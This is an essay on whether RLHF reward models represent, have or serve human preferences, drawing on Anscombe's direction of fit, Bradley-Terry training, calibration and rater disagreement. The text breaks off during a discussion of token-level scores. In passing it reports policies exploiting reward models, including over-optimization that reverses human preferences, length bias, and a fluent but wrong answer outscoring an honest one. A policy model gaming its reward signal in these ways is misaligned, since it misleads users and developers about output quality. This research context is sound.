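# Do Reward Models Want Anything? Direction of Fit in Systems Trained to Predict Human Preferences

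## Reward models, beliefs and desires: the background

A reward model is a neural network that developers train to predict which of two outputs people will prefer. It gives each output a numerical score, and a higher score means that people are more likely to choose that output over another. Developers then use the scores to train another network, typically the language model behind a chatbot, by adjusting it until its outputs score higher. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

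A score used as a prediction resembles a weather forecast, since it is right or wrong depending on what people choose. It is more like a wish or an order when used as a training signal, since something else has to change to match it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe both uses in consecutive sentences of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They trained a network "to predict which model output our labelers would prefer", then used it as the reward function for their language model. Philosophers commonly distinguish beliefs, which are something like forecasts, from desires, which are something like wishes, so it is natural to ask whether a score is a belief or a desire. It may be neither, if a reward model has no states of mind.

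### From people's choices to a trained model

Reward models exist because a system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of hours of practice, and paying people to grade all of it would be too expensive. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to judge less than 1% of what their systems did and trained a network to predict their judgments of the rest. The systems controlled simulated robots or played Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, which usually took them three to five seconds. About an hour of this judging was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is hard to write a scoring rule by hand.

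*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the method to language, using summaries of Reddit posts. Its three-stage procedure was later used to train InstructGPT.

A reward model is trained on choices made by people called raters. Stiennon and colleagues published 64,832 comparisons in which a rater read a post and two candidate summaries and picked the better summary. Their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so even a perfect predictor of one person's choices would often be wrong about another's. A choice is also only relative. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be preferred to the alternative, and that both may be incorrect.

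To train the reward model on these comparisons, the researchers took a language model that could already summarize, added a final layer that outputs one number, and trained the network to score the summaries raters had picked above the ones they had passed over. The training formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. The finished network can score summaries that no rater has read.

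The next step is to train the policy, the network that writes the outputs. The policy produces a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards outputs that scored well. No person takes part in this loop. Researchers say that they optimize the policy *against* the reward model, by which they mean only that they adjust the policy so that its outputs score higher. Afterwards they can collect new comparisons of the updated policy's summaries and repeat the process.

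The method worked well in Stiennon and colleagues' tests. People preferred a fairly small policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. But a policy learns to produce what a particular group prefers. Ouyang and colleagues, who hired about 40 contractors, write that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of mostly their own raters and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly.

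Lambert reports that by 2026 developers train models in many more stages than before. For reasoning problems with checkable answers, they often reward a model for passing an automatic check, which doesn't require predicting anyone's preferences. AI systems also supply part of the comparison data that once came only from people. But developers still use learned reward models. The published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, uses them in the last stage for general requests, where no automatic check is available.

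### The shopping list and the detective's record

Philosophers usually introduce the difference between belief and desire with an example from section 32 of *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If neither makes a mistake, the two lists will contain the same items, and a stranger who found them could not tell which was which.

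The two lists differ in how a mistake is corrected. Suppose the shopping list has butter on it and the man comes home with margarine. Anscombe writes that "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance", and it would be absurd for the man to correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the detective has written "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the right correction is to rewrite the entry. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) describes the contrast in terms of what each man alters, which is the list for the detective and the contents of the basket for the shopper.

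Anscombe's test applies only where the mismatch, "and this alone", constitutes a mistake. A natural reading is that she is setting aside lists that were foolish to begin with. If the household needed flour and somebody wrote "butter", the list contains a mistake, but the mistake has nothing to do with what went into the basket.

Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge and finds none should drop the belief. Someone who wants milk there and finds none can keep the desire and satisfy it by getting some. Philosophers say that belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit and desire a world-to-mind one, where the first term names the side that has to fit the other. Frost (2012) warns in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* that these labels confuse people because they sound like directions of causation. Rain causes the belief that it is raining, so causation runs from world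 to mind, yet the belief's direction of fit is mind-to-world.

The distinction also applies to things without minds. *Against representations with two directions of fit*, a paper on the philosophy of social institutions, includes speed limit signs and speed indicators among its examples. Both can display the number 50. If a car passes at 60, the driver is at fault for exceeding the limit on the sign, but an indicator that reads 50 is itself wrong. Neither device believes or wants anything, so establishing the direction of fit of a reward model's scores would not settle whether the model has beliefs or desires.

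A reward model's scores can seem like either beliefs or desires. If a summary scores highly but raters dislike it, researchers treat the score as the error, like a wrong entry in the detective's notes. If the policy writes a summary that scores badly, they keep the score and change the policy, much as the shopper changes what is in his basket. But the comparison with the shopper is looser than it looks, because a low score for a bad summary is an accurate prediction, not an unfulfilled desire. The pressure for high scores comes from the training procedure, which changes the policy to raise them. A large part of the puzzle is whether that pressure belongs to the score itself or only to its surroundings.

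### How the idea got its name

Anscombe never used the phrase "direction of fit". J. L. Austin had used it a few years earlier, in *How to talk* (1953), to distinguish several kinds of assertion, but he did not apply it to desires. John Searle gave it its present use, first for speech acts such as statements and orders in the 1970s and then for mental states in 1983. He explained it as "responsibility for fitting". On his view, a false belief is itself at fault, and changing it corrects the situation. When a desire goes unmet, the fault lies "so to speak" with the world, and giving up the desire does not correct things in the same way. The philosopher Mikhail Kissine, setting out Searle's view, adds that the world is at fault at least from the viewpoint of the person who has the desire. This qualification matters for a reward model because it is unclear that there is any such viewpoint.

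The slogan that beliefs aim at the true and desires at realization comes from Mark Platts (1979), who endorsed it only half-heartedly. He described the idea that the world should change to fit our desires as a crude way of putting it, and he worried that every desire has some belief mixed into it.

Frost thinks this whole development was a mistake. Anscombe wrote about intentions and orders, and Searle and Platts replaced these with desires. On Frost's reading, she was comparing a mistake in judgment with a mistake in performance, which is something a person *does*, and she had no theory of two mirror-image kinds of mental state. Philosophers who still use direction of fit disagree over whether to define it by what ought to change or by what tends to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) offers a modest analogy, that beliefs are like declarative sentences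 and desires like imperatives, and reports little sign of consensus on what the analogy literally means. Anscombe's question about where the mistake lies assumes less than any of these theories, so it is the safer place to start.

### Representing, having and serving a preference

A claim about a reward model's "preference" could mean one of three things. The first is that the model represents a preference, meaning that something in the network carries information, accurate or not, about what raters would choose. The second is that the model has a preference, meaning that the network itself favors one outcome over another. The third is that the model helps satisfy a preference, by bringing the policy's outputs closer to what raters want than they would otherwise be.

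In ordinary life, people easily distinguish knowing what someone wants from wanting it themselves. A woman who dislikes liquorice can know that her friend loves it and buy him a bag. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, rely on something close to this ability when they argue that machines could learn what users intend, noting that most humans manage to learn the intentions of others. Learning what someone wants means gaining knowledge about them, which is possible even when their wants seem baffling.

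The other combinations occur too. A market researcher may record which soap shoppers like best in a report that nobody acts on. Someone who craves a mango but has none, and doesn't want to go to the shops, has a preference that nothing serves. A sunny Saturday serves a family's preference for a picnic, though the weather neither represents that preference nor has one.

The liquorice case differs from that of a reward model in an important way. The woman's knowledge leads to a purchase because she wants to please her friend. A reward model's scores affect training because engineers who wanted a better policy connected them to a training algorithm. This explains how the raters' preferences can be served even if the network wants nothing, but it doesn't rule out that the network wants something.

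Published results support the claims that reward models represent and serve people's preferences much better than the claim that they have preferences of their own. Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model on summaries of news articles, which they had not trained it on. It matched raters' choices 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as raters matched one another (66.9%). That is good evidence that its scores carry information about what people choose. Head-to-head tests of the policy's summaries show that using the scores served those people. Neither result bears on whether the network favors anything. The paper's wording can obscure this point, since it describes the reward models as "preferring" certain summaries when it means only that they scored those summaries higher.

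### False prediction or odd taste

The answer affects how we should describe a reward model's failures. Stiennon and colleagues had raters make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether the edited version scored higher. When the edits made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. The researchers call this a bias towards longer summaries.

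When a reward model scores a longer text above a shorter one that raters prefer, the score could reflect a false prediction or an unusual preference for length. If it is a prediction, the network underestimates how often people will choose the shorter text, and their choices prove it wrong. But people's choices can't refute a preference; they show only that the network's preference differs from the raters'.

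Stiennon and colleagues lean towards treating the reward model as a predictor. They write that it "isn't a perfect representation of our labeler preferences", and they attribute this to its limited capacity and to a small amount of data from a narrow range of summaries. A more dramatic failure in the same paper is harder to classify. When they optimized policies increasingly hard against an early reward model, raters liked the summaries better for a while and then worse, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The model might have been making bad predictions far outside its training data, or it might have had strange preferences that became apparent only when policies were optimized to satisfy them. Researchers would want to retrain the model in either case, since people try to reform tastes as well as correct errors, so their wish to retrain it doesn't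 show which explanation is right.

The answer also bears on whether a reward model could have desires at all. In people, a desire comes with tendencies to act, feel and think in certain ways. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Nora wants tea, so she tends to make some, enjoys the thought of it, and keeps thinking about it. A reward model takes in text and returns a number, so it seems a poor candidate for desire on the most widely held theory, which identifies a desire with a disposition to act. But the encyclopedia also describes a theory that ties desire to reward-based learning. On that theory, a creature that could neither move nor feel might still want things if it represented them and learned in the right way. A reward model's scores drive roughly that kind of learning, though the learning takes place in another network.

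## How a reward model is fitted to raters' choices

### From two outputs to a predicted share

A training example for a reward model consists of a prompt, two responses, and a rater's choice between them. Raters often give more detail than this. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had raters pick one of six options, from the first response being much better to the second being much better, or else reject both. But developers commonly discard this detail. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert describes early work that used an eight-point scale but kept only which response the rater preferred. Ouyang and colleagues saved time by asking raters to rank four to nine responses at once, which gave them 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

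The network takes in the prompt together with output A and returns a score, r(A). It then does the same for output B. It never takes in the two outputs side by side, so the comparison happens outside the network, in a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on the subject, calls it the backbone of reward modeling:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

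P(A over B) is the predicted probability that a rater will choose A. The sigmoid function turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1.0 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 2.0 gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) equate one point of reward-model score with about 174 Elo points.

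The formula limits what the network can predict. If A's score is 1.0 above B's and B's is 1.0 above C's, then A's must be 2.0 above C's, however raters choose between A and C. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that real preferences often violate the assumptions behind the formula, including that preferences never run in a circle, that one number captures them, and that it makes no difference who the rater is. Suppose 60% of raters choose A over B, 60% choose B over C, and 60% choose C over A. No three scores fit these figures. The best fit gives all three outputs the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair and is off by ten percentage points however much data developers collect.

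### The loss and the weight update

Training uses a measure called the loss, which is how badly the model's predictions fit the raters' choices. For each choice, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the output the rater picked. The loss is close to zero if that probability was 99%, and 1.31 if it was 27%. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that this makes reward modeling logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences between scores.

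A reward model might give summary A a score of 2.0 and summary B a score of 1.0. The gap is 1.0, so the model predicts that 73% of raters will choose A. If only 40 of 100 raters choose A, each of those 40 choices has a loss of 0.313 and each of the 60 choices of B has a loss of 1.313, for an average of 0.913.

To find out which way the gap should move, the training algorithm computes the slope of the average loss. The slope turns out to be very simple:

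slope = predicted share − actual share = 0.731 − 0.400 = 0.331

A positive slope means that a smaller gap would give a smaller loss. Each choice of A pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.269, the probability the model gave to B. Each choice of B pushes it down with a strength of 0.731, the probability the model gave to A. The 40 choices of A push up with a total strength of 10.8, and the 60 choices of B push down with a total of 43.9, so the gap shrinks. The two sides balance only when the predicted share for A is 40%, since 40 × 0.6 and 60 × 0.4 are both 24. That prediction corresponds to a gap of ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41.

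If the algorithm could change the two scores directly, subtracting the slope from r(A) and adding it to r(B) at each step, they would move as follows (figures rounded):

| Step | r(A) | r(B) | Gap | Predicted share for A | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 73% | 0.913 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 0.34 | 58% | 0.741 |
| 2 | 1.49 | 1.51 | −0.03 | 49% | 0.690 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 1.61 | −0.21 | 45% | 0.677 |
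| Limit | 1.30 | 1.70 | −0.41 | 40% | 0.673 |

The loss never reaches zero, because the raters disagree with each other and no prediction can match them all.

In a real network the algorithm changes the scores indirectly, by adjusting weights. For each weight it calculates how a small change would affect r(A) and r(B), multiplies the difference between those effects by the slope, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The same weights produce the scores of every other text, so correcting the prediction for one pair shifts the predictions for many others, which is how the network learns to score outputs that nobody has rated.

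Developers seldom have 100 raters for one pair, so the network has to learn a figure like 40% from choices on similar pairs. If a pair has only one rater and she picks B, widening the gap in B's favor always lowers the loss, and only conflicting choices on similar pairs limit the gap. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset, the network overfitted in a single pass, matching the particular choices in its training data at the expense of new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

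When several raters have judged the same pair, developers can train on the share who chose A or on the majority verdict. In the example, a majority verdict would count all 100 raters as choosing B, and training would push A's predicted share towards zero. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained models both ways and found smaller gaps between scores in those trained on shares. They see a limitation even in training on shares, because a model of this kind can represent disagreement only as a small gap. Its scores are close together both when raters are split between two very different answers and when they can hardly tell the answers apart.

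The model predicted that raters would choose A 73 times, but they chose it 40 times, so the algorithm changed the prediction to fit their choices, as the detective would correct his record. In this respect the model's state is like a belief, which should change to fit the world.

### The arbitrary zero

Add 5 to both scores in the example, so that A has 7.0 and B has 6.0. The gap is still 1.0 and the prediction is still 73%. The same goes for any constant c:

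(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B)

Zhao proves a slightly stronger result, that the constant can be different for every prompt without changing any prediction. In the table, the two scores add up to 3.0 in every row because the loss moves them by equal amounts in opposite directions. The raters' choices don't determine whether the two scores should average 1.5 or 1,500.

Only differences between scores for the same prompt predict raters' choices, so a score of 2.0 on its own is neither true nor false of raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns engineers that it isn't the probability that the response is correct, either. A summary that scores 3.0 for one post need not be more popular than one that scores 1.0 for another, and two reward models could give the same summary 2.0 and −40 while making identical predictions about what raters will choose.

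Developers set the zero wherever it is convenient. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted all their scores so that answers written by their own raters averaged 0. The arbitrary zero can cause trouble for researchers who train several scoring networks and use the spread of their scores to measure uncertainty. If each network had a different zero, the spread would be large even when they all made the same predictions. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods, therefore describes a penalty that keeps scores centered on zero.

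Multiplying every score by the same number changes the predictions, unlike adding the same amount to each. Doubling every score in the example increases the gap from 1.0 to 2.0 and the prediction from 73% to 88%, which can be shown to be wrong by comparing it with raters' choices.

If a reward model has anything like beliefs about raters, those beliefs must be comparative, such as "about 73% would choose A over B". This doesn't show that the scores are preferences. Preferences are comparative too, and the utility functions economists use to describe them have an arbitrary zero, as the scores do. But many things unrelated to wanting, such as chess ratings, share both features.

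### How far raters agree

In the example, a model that always predicts B for this pair will be correct on 60% of the individual choices, and no model can do better without information about who is choosing.

Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired only for evaluation, agreed 77.3% of the time. Bai and colleagues gave their crowdworkers much more freedom to decide what counted as helpful, and found that the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

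Raters can appear to agree far more in newer datasets. Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89 for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They recruited specialists for subjects such as programming, which probably helped. But they also kept only the three ratings of each pair that were closest together, and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart. The 0.89 therefore measures agreement only among the ratings they kept, and a model trained on those ratings sees less disagreement than there was among all the raters.

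*TASTE* (2026), a set of designers' judgments of AI-generated graphics, uses such a ceiling to identify models that have probably seen some of the answers. Five raters judged each pair, and a randomly chosen rater sided with the majority 74.1% of the time. *TASTE* treats any model with more than 78% accuracy as suspect.

### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the output the rater chose has the higher score. The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't affect it.

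Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by the raters they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by the others. The first figure is almost exactly the rate at which those raters agreed with each other, and the small drop suggests that most of what the models had learned carried over to new raters.

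Reported accuracy in 2025 and 2026 ranges from about 60% to over 95%, mainly because the tests differ. Wang and colleagues report that the top models exceed 95% on RewardBench, once the standard test, but they no longer consider it a useful one. For instance, right and wrong answers to its mathematics questions were formatted differently, so a model could score well without following the mathematics. Their best reward models reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, a harder replacement, and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten points above the previous best. Fang and colleagues got much lower figures when they tested small models on PPE-P, which consists of people's choices between chatbot answers. A standard reward model trained on *HelpSteer3-Preference* was right 60.9% of the time there, compared with 79.4% on RewardBench.

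Part of that difference arises because many benchmarks fix in advance which answer is better, so their accuracy figures can exceed the rate at which ordinary raters agree. The loss trains a reward model to predict raters' choices, which is not quite what these benchmarks measure. One of Bai and colleagues' test questions asked how American presidential elections work. The reward models strongly favored a long, fluent and subtly wrong answer over one that admitted ignorance and suggested a search, which the researchers considered better. The researchers call this a failure of honesty, and their test counts it as an error. But it may have correctly predicted what crowdworkers would choose, because they did little fact-checking and often chose answers with web links that didn't work.

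*RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2025) concludes that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a reward model to give good results when developers train a policy on its scores.

### Calibration

A reward model is well calibrated if its probabilities match raters' choices, so that raters choose the favored output in 73% of the pairs where the model gives it a 73% chance of being chosen. Doubling every score would not change accuracy but could ruin calibration, so calibration is the better test of whether the sizes of the gaps between scores are meaningful.

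Bai and colleagues tested this by plotting their models' accuracy against the size of the score gap. Models trained only on helpfulness choices followed the Bradley-Terry curve closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning they were right somewhat more often than their score gaps implied. The researchers concluded that the scores could be trusted as probabilities, at least for text like the training data. Accuracy was lower when both outputs had high scores, partly because good answers are harder to tell apart and partly because the training data contained fewer of them.

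More recent results are mixed. *RewardUQ* reports average calibration errors below 0.1, so a typical prediction was within ten percentage points of the observed frequency, though smaller models were a little overconfident when they clearly favored one answer. These models were trained on a dataset that Wang and colleagues describe as labeled by GPT-4, and they were tested on RewardBench, so the result concerns agreement with a benchmark's answers more than with people. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) examined reward models on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four answers. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated, but the relationship was imperfect and was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

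Results are worse in tests on people's own choices. Fang and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The model that predicted 60.9% of the choices in PPE-P correctly scored 0.267, and a version trained on majority verdicts scored 0.285. Both usually picked the right side, but they were so overconfident that answering 50% every time would have scored better. A model trained on another dataset scored 0.236, but its majority-verdict version scored 0.295.

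Calibration is measured over groups of pairs, so even a well-calibrated model can be wrong about each pair. Suppose a model predicts 73% agreement for a group of pairs. If 96% of raters choose the favored output in half of the pairs and raters split evenly on the other half, the average is 73% and the model counts as well calibrated, although every prediction is off by 23 percentage points. Researchers need many raters per pair to detect this, and *Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes that most datasets have too few for reliable estimates. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) was able to examine disputed cases. It found that the correlation between a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores and human ratings was 0.246 over all 500 test items and 0.167 over the 375 items that people disagreed about most. Some decline is expected when the clear cases are removed, but the correlation was already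 low over the full set.

### Is being corrected enough for belief?

The fact that raters' choices correct a reward model's scores during training does not by itself show that the model has beliefs about raters. All supervised learning adjusts a system until its outputs match recorded examples, so the same reasoning would attribute beliefs to every supervised learner. For example, a bank might use logistic regression to predict from income and debt whether a customer will repay a loan. New repayment records change the regression's two coefficients by the same rule that changes a reward model's weights, yet hardly anyone would say that the coefficients believe something about borrowers.

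Someone who thinks reward models have beliefs could answer that a large network is nothing like a pair of coefficients, because it carries a great deal of information about language and people. That difference may be important, but then the case for belief rests on that information and how the network uses it, and no longer on the fact that data corrected the network.

The correction also happens largely outside the network. A separate program computes the loss and changes the weights. If raters' tastes changed after training ended, the model would keep making the old predictions until someone retrained it. By contrast, a person who believes that a shop shuts at six and finds it locked at five can usually revise her belief herself. The contrast has limits, because people also hold on to beliefs against all the evidence, and we still call them beliefs. Being corrected by data isn't sufficient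 for having a belief, and it may not be necessary.

Direct preference optimization makes the difference between being corrected by data and having a belief easier to see. It uses the same comparisons and the same loss, but no separate reward model. As Zhao explains, it replaces the score of an output with a measure of how much more likely the policy is to write that output than a fixed reference model is. When a rater picks B, training makes the policy more likely to write B and less likely to write A. The raters' choices correct the policy just as they would correct a reward model, but they change a tendency to do something. This is closer to the shopper learning to bring home butter than to the detective rewriting his record. Someone who thinks that being corrected by data is enough for belief would have to count the policy's tendency to write B as a belief about raters.

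## What the scores represent: raters' preferences, quality, or leanings of the model's own

Anyone who says a reward model has beliefs has to explain what those beliefs are about. The most obvious candidate is raters' choices, since the training data contain no other information about how good an output is. The beliefs could also be about whatever raters respond to, such as accuracy, length or tone, because a network may predict their choices by tracking those features.

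### Four readings of a score gap

Suppose a model scores answer B 1.0 above answer A. If the gap represents something, there should be circumstances in which it is wrong, and these differ from one reading to another:

| What the gap might represent | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|
| What these raters would click | The same raters, with the same instructions, mostly choose A |
| What people prefer | People in general, with time to think, mostly prefer A |
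| Which answer is better | A is more accurate or more useful, whoever chooses it |
| How far each answer falls short of the best course | A leaves the user closer to the best result still within reach |

Researchers often equate raters' clicks with their preferences. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual idealization, in which each rater's label is a random draw from the preferences of the population. Raters who hurry, or who follow a developer's instructions against their own taste, don't fit this idealization. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, question the deeper assumption that people have preferences that numbers can measure. They cite behavioral economists who doubt that preferences exist at all and regard them as a way of summarizing habits, norms and duties. Lambert et al. use the name "reward model"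 because it fits the network's job as a target for training, not because they think it represents human values accurately.

Most test pairs can't separate these readings, because a summary that gets the facts right is usually better, more popular and more often chosen. The useful pairs are those for which the readings predict different scores. One such pair contains the fluent but wrong answer about American elections that Bai and colleagues' models favored. A single pair proves little, though, because a model that represented quality could have got its facts wrong. A stricter test would use falsehoods that the underlying language model correctly identifies as false when asked. If the reward model still gave high scores to the falsehoods that raters fall for, its scores would track raters' choices rather than quality.

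The loss depends only on how well the scores predict choices, which supports the view that the scores represent raters' preferences. But the loss does not determine how the network makes its predictions. A bookmaker may predict the judges' marks in a skating contest by working out who skates best, and his odds then carry information about both the marks and the quality of the skating.

### Rewards and shortfalls

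The idea that scores measure a shortfall comes from work on robots and games, where a system earns points, called rewards, at each step. Christiano and colleagues' method, like most of its successors, assumes that people shown two clips prefer whichever earns more points. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, think this is a poor account of how people choose. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends just before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to hit the wall escapes with only a scrape. The second car loses points for the scrape while the first has lost none yet, so the usual assumption favors the first clip, though most people would presumably prefer the second.

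Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, which measures how much worse a system's moves are than the best moves open to it. Suppose a robot is six steps from its goal and loses one point for every step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. It loses two points in both clips, so the usual assumption predicts that raters will split evenly. But after walking away, the robot needs eight more steps to reach the goal, for a total of ten instead of six. That clip therefore has a regret of 4, while the clip in which it walks towards the goal has a regret of 0. With regret in place of scores, the sigmoid formula predicts that 98% of raters will choose the clip in which the robot walks towards the goal.

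Researchers call the same quantity with its sign reversed the optimal advantage. For an action a in a situation s:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

V\*(s) is the most the system can expect to earn from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) is the most it can expect if it starts with action a. An action's advantage is Q\*(s, a) minus V\*(s), so the best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. When Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences about a game played on a grid, regret predicted those preferences better than points did.

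*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) shows that if people choose by regret, the numbers a reward model learns approximate advantages, even if researchers call them rewards. This is because training finds whatever numbers, added up over a clip, best predict people's choices.

Treating advantages as rewards does little harm in theory. If the advantages are exact, a system that maximizes their total does best by taking an action with an advantage of 0 at every step, which is the right thing to do anyway. In practice, any model fitted to comparisons has an arbitrary zero point, so the learned values may all be too high. If going round in a circle then earns a positive total, a system that maximizes the total will circle forever instead of finishing its task.

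Knox and colleagues apply the argument to chatbots, which developers commonly train to maximize the score of the next reply alone, although a reply can affect the rest of the conversation. If the scores are rewards, this choice is odd and nobody has justified it, but it makes sense if they are advantages, because an advantage already accounts for later turns. The training algorithm is the same either way. For a task that ends with a single answer, such as summarizing a post, the two accounts also lead to the same predictions about raters.

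The advantage reading has weaker support for chatbots than for grid games, where a computer can work out the best course of action exactly, which nobody can do for a joke or a letter of condolence. Even if the reading is right, representing a shortfall is different from wanting to reduce it.

The best course of action also depends on who will take it. A short road along a cliff edge may suit an expert driver but be a terrible choice for a learner. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether raters take this into account. One group watched a simulated self-driving car obey the traffic laws and overtake a slower car. A second group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos of legal driving, each with a faster car and a more cautious one.

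People who had seen the crash leaned further towards the cautious videos than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). This result is only suggestive, because the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the third. The researchers also analyzed only 138 of their 259 participants, mostly because the others had failed attention checks, and counted only answers given with extremely high confidence.

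If it holds up, two groups of raters can agree about what good driving is and still choose differently because they expect different behavior from the car. A reward model that takes only the videos as input would absorb those expectations into its scores. Its predictions of the choices made by people who saw the crash could be very accurate, yet its scores could be misleading about what a competent car should do. In a grid world with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues used a simulated rater's choices to train a system whose moves never slipped. Its average return was 7.92 when the rater expected flawless moves, but 3.47 when the rater expected it to move at random half the time.

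### Pooled raters

The phrase "what people prefer" hides another difficulty, because people disagree and a reward model gives each answer only one score. Suppose 100 raters compare three answers in every pairing. Sixty of them rank the answers A, B, C, and the other forty rank them B, C, A. The scores that fit their choices best are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, which give these predictions:

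| Pair | Raters who choose the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Most raters like A best, and it beats each of the other answers 60% to 40%. Yet B gets the highest score, because everyone prefers it to C while forty raters put A last. The model ranks the answers B, A, C, which no rater does, and it wrongly predicts that most raters would choose B over A. If the raters had compared only A and B, A would have scored higher. The gap between two answers' scores therefore depends partly on how each does against a third, so it can't simply represent how people compare the two.

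*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general result of this kind. If data is unlimited, every pair of answers is compared equally often, and the model can give any answer any score, then the scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is, in effect, the average share of raters who choose it over each of the others. In the example, that is 70% for B, 60% for A and 20% for C. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so real models tend toward this ranking but may not match it exactly.

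Borda count measures how often people choose an answer, but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The information is vital to a minority. Users would be better off on average if the chatbot mentioned the grants, but a reward model trained on their choices would score answers higher if they left the grants out.

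More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this, since the researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. If raters differ only through random noise that affects every answer equally, the scores normally rank answers by average benefit, and it is more plausible to read them as measures of quality.

Giving raters different instructions can have the same effect as using raters with different preferences. In a dataset from Bai and colleagues, some raters judged which answer was more helpful and others judged which was more harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models on these comparisons and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, and one trained only on harmlessness did so for 3.7%. A model trained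 on both did so for 25.1%, although no rater had been asked to balance helpfulness against harmlessness.

### Scores for every word

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found patterns in reward models' scores that seem to come partly from sources other than the raters. They gave ten high-ranking open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every possible one-token answer. Tokens are the units of text a network processes, including words, fragments of words, emoji and bits of computer code. Models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 of them, and models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000.

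Two models from the same developer gave very different results. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest and also gave high scores to "felicity", "wonder", "HOPE" and "sonder", an obscure word from 2012 for the realization that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for murder and rape, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to scraps of code such as ".assertFalse". Some words for minorities also scored very low, including "blacks" in the Gemma-based model and "homosexuals" in the Llama-based one. The researchers suspect that such words occur disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected answers of the training data.

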